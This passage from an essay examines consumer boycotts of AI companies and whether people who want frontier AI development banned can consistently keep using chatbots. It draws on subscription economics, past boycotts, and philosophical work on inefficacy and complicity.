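The real effect would probably be smaller, partly because AI companies are short of chips. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. During such a shortage, a customer who leaves frees chips for other customers or for research.

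Companies can also use investors' money to replace lost revenue. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it can't easily cancel those contracts if some subscribers leave.

Anthropic depends less on investors for its running costs than OpenAI does. Its third-quarter revenue covered about 97% of its operating expenses, while OpenAI's covered less than half of its adjusted spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at 55 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, though the figure doesn't separate research from serving customers. A subscriber who moved from ChatGPT to Claude therefore still helped pay for frontier development,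 perhaps more directly than before.

### User numbers, investors and free accounts

Lost customers could matter more if they discourage investors. OpenAI now hopes to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its yearly revenue. At that ratio, one cancelled subscription reduces the company's value by $6,000, and 1.5 million reduce it by $9 billion. OpenAI would not lose that amount in cash, but it would have to sell 1.61% of itself instead of 1.60% to raise the same $20 billion.

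A larger shortfall in sales could affect how much money investors provide. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales pace had not grown in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan. OpenAI is also seeking less money, at a lower valuation, than it did in September, and weak sales may have contributed to this. If the 20% refers to revenue, though, the shortfall is at least $2 billion a quarter, more than twenty times what the claimed cancellations would explain.

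Free accounts bring in no subscription fees, but they add to the user numbers that investors see and give OpenAI an audience for advertisements. *Quit ChatGPT*, a Guardian article by the historian Rutger Bregman, warns free users that their conversations help OpenAI too. The company can train its models on conversations from ordinary accounts, free or paid, unless the user turns this off in the settings, so a user who objects only to supplying data does not have to leave. One person's conversations probably make almost no difference to later models, because hundreds of millions of other people use ChatGPT.

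Serving free users costs OpenAI some money. In 2025 the company spent about $14.8 billion on everything except research, or around $16 for each of its 900 million weekly users, and that includes marketing, administration and service for paying customers. Someone who stops using a free account probably saves OpenAI a few dollars a year while depriving it of a possible future subscriber. It is hard to say which matters more, but neither is likely to have a noticeable effect on research. For the same reason, using a free account heavily to run up OpenAI's bills would be a poor form of protest.

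### Using only older models

A milder proposal is to keep using AI but use only older models, so that companies gain nothing from releasing new ones. This achieves little with a subscription, because the customer pays the same $20 whichever model they choose. It makes more sense for programmers and businesses that pay for each use, since the AI company can see which models earn money. If enough of them refused every new model for its first year, the AI company would take longer to recover the cost of training it and might be slower to pay for the next one.

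Companies decide how long their old models stay available. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Complaints from subscribers led OpenAI to restore the model within days, but the company withdrew it again about six months later, in February 2026, around the time Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* described the new boycott. A customer who always stays one generation behind also ends up paying for every generation, but later than other customers.

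Open models avoid this problem, because no company can withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. A person can run gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on a single H100, and smaller models on a good laptop. The developer gets no money or conversations from people who run the model on their own machines. Their downloads may still add slightly to the model's popularity, which the developer can use to attract investors or staff. Even so, this is probably the only kind of older-models boycott that users can keep up indefinitely.

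### What other boycotts have achieved

Boycotts sometimes reduce sales substantially. After France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, some Americans stopped buying French wine. The economists Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2009 that the boycott cut weekly sales by 26% at its peak and by 13% over six months. In 2023, conservatives boycotted Bud Light over its promotion with a transgender influencer, and its American sales fell by more than a quarter.

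However, online support for a boycott can be a bad guide to sales. In 2020 the head of Goya Foods praised Trump, and calls for a boycott were far more common on social media than calls to support the company. Yet Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu (2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, though the increase disappeared within three weeks. This is a good reason to distrust a total like QuitGPT's, which counts shares on social media.

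The sociologist Brayden King studied more than a hundred boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Fewer than a third of the companies conceded anything to the protesters. Press coverage mattered more than lost sales. A company's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national coverage, and companies whose reputations had already suffered were more likely to give way. OpenAI isn't yet publicly traded, so bad publicity can't lower its share price in the same way. The company hopes to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and a boycott then might worry its executives more.

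Alberto tries to estimate how many people it would take to threaten ChatGPT. He cites an experiment in which groups of 20 people abandoned an established convention once a committed minority reached 25%. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. He admits that the experiment is a poor guide to consumer products. Its participants had to agree with one another, but people can use Claude even if their friends use ChatGPT.

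Bregman argues that boycotts work when they have a single clear target and people can easily buy something else. That is good advice for punishing one company, and QuitGPT followed it. But for people who want less AI development, the main problem is that an easy alternative keeps their money in the industry. Similarly, a boycott of Bud Light doesn't reduce total beer consumption by much if drinkers switch to another brand.

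In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called for a boycott of generative AI on grounds of risk (Marcus, 2026, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*). He doesn't expect extinction but fears engineered germs, attacks on infrastructure, and wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation. He wants a pause until companies can make AI trustworthy, and sees no reason for a permanent ban. He doesn't object to search engines or route planners.

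His boycott is much more demanding than QuitGPT was, since people would have to give up chatbots altogether. Employers would also have to join, because an employee can't cancel a company's contract. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. Even if every individual subscriber left, OpenAI would lose at most about two months of research a year.

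Marcus calls a boycott a last resort because he doubts that the government will act. King's results suggest that a boycott's greatest value might be the attention it attracts, which could make a law more likely. A law could slow both OpenAI and Anthropic, which customers can't do by switching from one to the other.

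## Using AI while wanting its development stopped

Marcus asks people who think AI is dangerous to stop using it, but many people who want to ban its development still use it. Scher and colleagues disclose in the acknowledgments of their draft treaty that they used language models for background research, drafting and polishing. They add that people wrote the vast majority of the text and reviewed all of it.

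Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask the public to give up chatbots either. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that under a ban "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away". It would change less often, and people could keep finding new uses for it. This depends on governments being able to check that the chips running existing models aren't also helping to develop stronger ones, and better checks would allow more services to continue.

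Some supporters of a ban work for the companies it would restrict. The Associated Press reported that multiple employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, does safety research at OpenAI. He thinks superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, expects the current path to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

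Users of an online forum about AI risk have also argued about whether to use chatbots. One compared it to eating at the best restaurant in town when the owner had killed your family and escaped punishment. The user thought most people would refuse to eat there, even though it would do no further harm, and felt a similar aversion to chatbots. Another replied that ChatGPT's makers had been reckless rather than malicious, and that using it was an obvious choice because it saved so much time. The first user thought most people would also avoid the restaurant if the owner had killed through recklessness.

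### The charge of hypocrisy

A critic could object that these people say AI companies may kill everyone, yet they pay those companies every month, add to the user numbers that attract investors, and tell colleagues how useful the product is. The critic could add that they want governments to imprison developers for up to 20 years but won't give up a $20 subscription themselves, so either they don't believe their own warnings or they expect other people to make all the sacrifices.

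The charge contains four claims: that the person's beliefs contradict each other, that their use of AI does harm, that it makes them complicit whatever its effect, and that it makes them less credible as an advocate. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### Whether the beliefs contradict each other

Someone can consistently think that nobody should develop superintelligence and that it's acceptable to use ChatGPT. Most proposed bans would leave existing models legal to use, so most users who support a ban aren't doing anything they want to outlaw.

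Even people who want to outlaw their own conduct can be consistent. In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling discussed ice hockey players who went without helmets but might have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore a helmet risked a small disadvantage against opponents who didn't. The rule would remove that disadvantage and make everyone's head safer.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose each of N users gets a benefit worth b a year from using AI, and each user's support for the industry does harm worth h to every person. Someone who quits alone loses b and avoids only h. If everyone has to quit, that person still loses b but avoids N × h. So the person would be better off under a rule for everyone, but worse off quitting alone, whenever

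h < b < N × h

With a billion users who each benefit by $500 a year, this is true for any h between a twenty-thousandth of a cent and $500. A ban on development alone would be even easier to accept, because users would keep today's models and lose only the improvements.

This explains why a self-interested person can want a rule without following it alone. But most people who campaign against extinction say they care about everyone, so they need to count the harm their own use does to all eight billion people.

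### Whether one person's use does harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the best-known argument that small individual acts count. His example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. The butcher doesn't notice each sale, but orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, one fewer sale would have spared 25 chickens.

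A shopper who can't predict the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position. The expected harm is

(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for every bird sold. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect bigger in proportion.

Suppose an AI company expands its research in steps of $100 million, and a subscriber adds about $100 a year to what the company can spend on it. This subscriber has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a step, so the expected effect is still $100 of research.

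Mark Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know more than Kagan assumes. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that one more sale won't cause any more printing. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. For example, many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a one-cent change in the price of an animal would hardly affect herd size.

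Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. If a shopper somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, buying the 67th would do no harm unless it encouraged others. The disagreement is mostly about how often people have information like this.

AI companies have a buffer too, since they can replace lost revenue with investors' money. But unlike Budolfson's T-shirts, which fall apart after a month, a dollar the company doesn't need now can be saved and spent on research next year. The expected effect of a subscription is therefore probably well below $100 of research, but not zero.

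In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out that if a buffer absorbs the effect of one person's purchases, it probably absorbs the effect of a few hundred people's too, so a small group has no more reason to boycott than an individual does. On this view, someone who wants AI development to stop doesn't have to quit using AI on their own, but should take seriously an invitation to join a boycott large enough to affect a company's plans.

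### Flying and eating meat

People who support a carbon tax often still fly. They argue, much as the hockey players do, that they would pay the tax if everyone had to, but that giving up flying on their own would achieve little. The comparison is unfair to AI users in one respect, because burning jet fuel directly warms the planet, whereas asking a chatbot a question brings superintelligence closer only if the user's money, data or enthusiasm helps a company develop a stronger model.

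In another respect, the comparison is too favorable to people who use AI while wanting its development stopped. A carbon tax treats some emissions as acceptable at the right price, and a passenger can pay someone to remove carbon from the air. People who want a ban on superintelligence don't consider any amount of it acceptable, and they have no way to pay someone to reverse AI progress.

Eating factory-farmed meat while opposing factory farms is harder to defend than using AI while wanting its development stopped. The chicken suffers to produce the meal, so the customer pays for what he wants to ban. A ChatGPT subscriber who fears that AI could cause human extinction pays partly to run a model that already exists, which he may not object to. But his subscription also helps pay for the development of the next model, which he wants stopped.

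The meat comparison fits much better when someone objects to how companies made today's models. A novelist who uses a chatbot despite thinking it exists only because its developer stole books is in nearly the same position as the diner. The comparison fits badly for someone who uses an open model on their own computer, because the developer receives no payment.

### Complicity without making a difference

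The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person can share responsibility for a wrong without making any difference to it. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses Kutz's example of the Allied firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. About 1,000 aircraft took part, and 999 would have killed just as many civilians. Each of the roughly 8,000 crewmen could truthfully say that he had made no difference. But Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally participates in what others do is accountable for it, and the crewmen clearly participated intentionally.

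It is much less clear that a subscriber participates in building superintelligence. The airmen shared a plan, and each meant to contribute to the raid. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet doesn't share OpenAI's plans for its next model. Levine gives the harder example of people who drive too fast on a busy road around Washington. Together they make the road deadly, but they have no common purpose, and one driver who slowed down might add to the danger. AI users are more like these drivers than like the airmen.

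Shareholders are closer to the airmen. Levine thinks someone who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem, even if they had no reason to know about the negligence. A shareholder also profits if the company succeeds. This would implicate many people who support a ban, since ordinary pension funds hold shares in companies such as Google and Microsoft.

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that nobody can be complicit in another person's wrong without making some difference to it. Budolfson similarly argues that a purchase doesn't support a factory farm if it doesn't change the farm's revenue. That argument applies less well to a chatbot subscription, because the customer pays the AI company directly and raises its revenue by $20 a month.

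Even if users are complicit, they don't necessarily have to stop. Levine thinks the airmen owed regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. Regret is less convincing from someone who plans to keep using AI, but an AI user might similarly owe some effort to get a law passed. A New York Times advice columnist, quoted by the design agency Big Medium, told a reader who thought AI was immoral that he should use it in limited ways and put his outrage into organised political action. This is sensible advice, but the columnist also said that the stakes of using or refusing AI were "just not that high", which someone who expects AI to cause human extinction would dispute.

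### The advocate's credibility

An argument for a ban is no weaker when a ChatGPT subscriber makes it. Scher and colleagues' estimate of how long sixteen chips need to train a forbidden model would be just as accurate if a chatbot had edited the text. But many people don't have time to check such estimates, so they reasonably look at how advocates behave.

The psychologist Shahzeen Attari and her colleagues David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2019 that people considered climate communicators less credible if they had a large carbon footprint, and were less willing to support the policies they recommended. Communicators who had since reduced their footprint regained much of their credibility. Campaigners against AI development may lose less credibility by using AI, because most Americans have used it themselves and most proposed bans would let them continue.

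An advocate's use of AI is weak evidence for the critic's claim that the advocate can't really believe the warnings. Someone terrified of superintelligence may keep a subscription because cancelling would do almost nothing to prevent it. Continued use would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if quitting were effective.

Some advocates may gain credibility from using AI. A person who works with the latest models every week is harder to dismiss as a technophobe and can describe from experience what those models do. Hiding that use would be riskier than disclosing it. If a journalist had discovered that Scher and colleagues had hidden their use of language models, the story would probably have been about deceit. Because they acknowledged it, critics can't accuse them of hiding it, though readers who object to AI-written text might still hold it against them.

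### The case for abstaining

One user on the forum found it odd that critics who worry about jobs or bad art avoid AI while some people who fear extinction promote it. The user's example was a contest for AI-written fiction, organised partly by people who warn about that danger. On this view, people who fear extinction should be the first to stop buying AI products.

The same user estimated the harm done by paying for a subscription. The estimate assumes that AI has a 1 in 8 chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of a billion lives, and that companies invest $2 trillion in developing it. If every dollar contributes equally to the risk, each $2,000 accounts for one expected death, so a subscriber who pays $20 a month is responsible for one about every eight years.

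Another participant objected that the harm isn't proportional to the money, because companies would get any lost money from someone else. That is correct, but when the possible harm is this large, even a tiny effect can matter. If only a thousandth of the subscriber's money had any effect, a year's subscription would still shorten someone's life by about two days, assuming the average person has 40 years left.

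A better reply is that the same enormous stakes apply to the good an advocate can do. If a ban would save an expected billion lives, then even on the original estimate, a subscription would be justified if it raised the chance of a ban by about one in eight billion each year. An AI model could plausibly do that by helping a researcher write a better treaty, but probably not by planning the researcher's holiday. Advocates should be wary of this reasoning, though, because people easily exaggerate the importance of their own work.

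Refusing AI might also put campaigners at a disadvantage, because industry supporters who kept using it could write more briefings and answer more objections. This is a good reason for Scher and colleagues to use language models, but not for everyone who signs a petition.

A stronger argument for abstaining, which doesn't depend on revenue, is that people become attached to what they use. The blog post *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* observes that by the time people understood how much jet emissions harm the climate, they were hooked on long-haul flights. Someone who depends on each new model to do their job may find reasons to oppose a ban when a legislature is ready to vote on it. A widely used and profitable industry is also harder to regulate. Yudkowsky and Soares would have people give up only future improvements, but even that will be harder once people have built careers around them.

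The post's author rejects the excuse that one person makes no difference, comparing it to saying that one raindrop can't wear away a mountain. But the author doesn't expect people to stop using AI, and thinks telling them to refuse it would be "righteous but ineffective". The author thinks legal accountability for AI companies is more promising.

Bowman reaches a similar compromise in *Against Vibes Part 2*. He thinks it is wrong to give the AI industry more power, but he doesn't think that using a model or paying for a subscription does so. He exaggerates when he claims that the industry would be just as powerful if everyone on earth boycotted it, since customers' payments cover much of the companies' costs and help attract investors. Despite his view of subscriptions, he has spent only $10 on AI, for experiments, and largely refuses to pay more because he thinks it is important to draw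 a line. He also thinks that using AI uncritically, or repeating the industry's claims about it, helps the companies more than a subscription does.

Another forum user planned to rely on open models and start paying for AI only once the paid services had reached their fourth generation. The user also planned not to tell most people that AI was useful. If each generation mattered equally to OpenAI's success, this would deny the company three-quarters of the user's support. The plan makes most sense for someone who can work nearly as well with older or weaker models.

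### What would be inconsistent

A person who wants a rule for everyone must be willing to obey it once it exists, and that willingness is a better test of their sincerity than whether they already follow it alone.

| What the person believes | What the person does | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should develop superintelligence | Uses a chatbot at work | Yes |
| Governments should destroy all models at GPT-4's level | Uses one until they do | Yes, if the reason is that quitting alone would achieve nothing |
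| Paying an AI company is always wrong, however small the effect | Keeps a subscription | No |
| Everyone has a duty to refuse AI now | Uses it privately and shames other users | No |
| Nobody should train a model above a legal limit | Hides chips to train one after the law passes | No |

It is doubtful whether someone who wants AI development to stop can justify promoting AI products. They can honestly tell a colleague that a chatbot writes good code. But urging thousands of followers to subscribe is hard to excuse as having no effect, because the aim is to increase subscriptions.

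The excuse also weakens as a person's influence grows. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and runs a company that trains frontier models. Scher and colleagues note that he has explained his participation by suggesting that superintelligence would arrive without him. He can consistently want a rule that binds every company, including his own, but he can't claim, as a subscriber can, that his contribution is too small to matter.

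### Working for a developer

Working for an AI developer is usually harder to defend than using its product, because an employee contributes far more to AI research. If the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies contributed equally, each would account for about 105 minutes of a year's research. A $20 subscription pays for at most 0.16 seconds of research at OpenAI, which is roughly 40,000 times less.

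The comparison exaggerates the effect of one of them resigning, since the company could usually hire someone else. An ordinary software engineer may be fairly easy to replace. But the treaty's drafters think only hundreds of people are critical to building frontier models, and a company would not absorb the loss of one of those people the way it absorbs a cancelled subscription.

On Kutz's account, employees are also more likely than customers to be complicit. He thinks a pacifist who works on a project for the US Department of Defense is accountable for what the department does, because she intentionally takes part in its work. An engineer who helps train a stronger model is in a similar position, even if she votes for politicians who would ban it. Gardner's objection would not help her much, because her work probably makes some difference.

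An employee's defence depends a great deal on what they work on. An engineer on AlphaFold or an alignment researcher has a fairly easy one, because their work would remain legal under most proposed bans. Safety researchers such as Cerón Uribe can add that companies will build these systems for now and someone should try to make them less dangerous. But safety work can also make a model easier to sell and reassure people who might otherwise demand a halt.

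AI company employees' support for a ban is unusually persuasive because they know the technology from the inside and might lose their jobs and some of the value of any shares they hold. The headline of Betz (2026), *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development*, mentions their endorsement before the bill's contents. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), a larger group of more than 1,200 employees at leading AI companies had asked the US government in the summer to support an international effort to pace development, which would mean slowing it but not necessarily banning it.

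This advantage justifies staying only if the employee uses it. Cerón Uribe and Scholz put their names to public statements that their employers may not have welcomed. An employee who privately agrees with them but says nothing, and works on making the next model more capable, has a much weaker defence than someone who pays $20 a month to use the current one.
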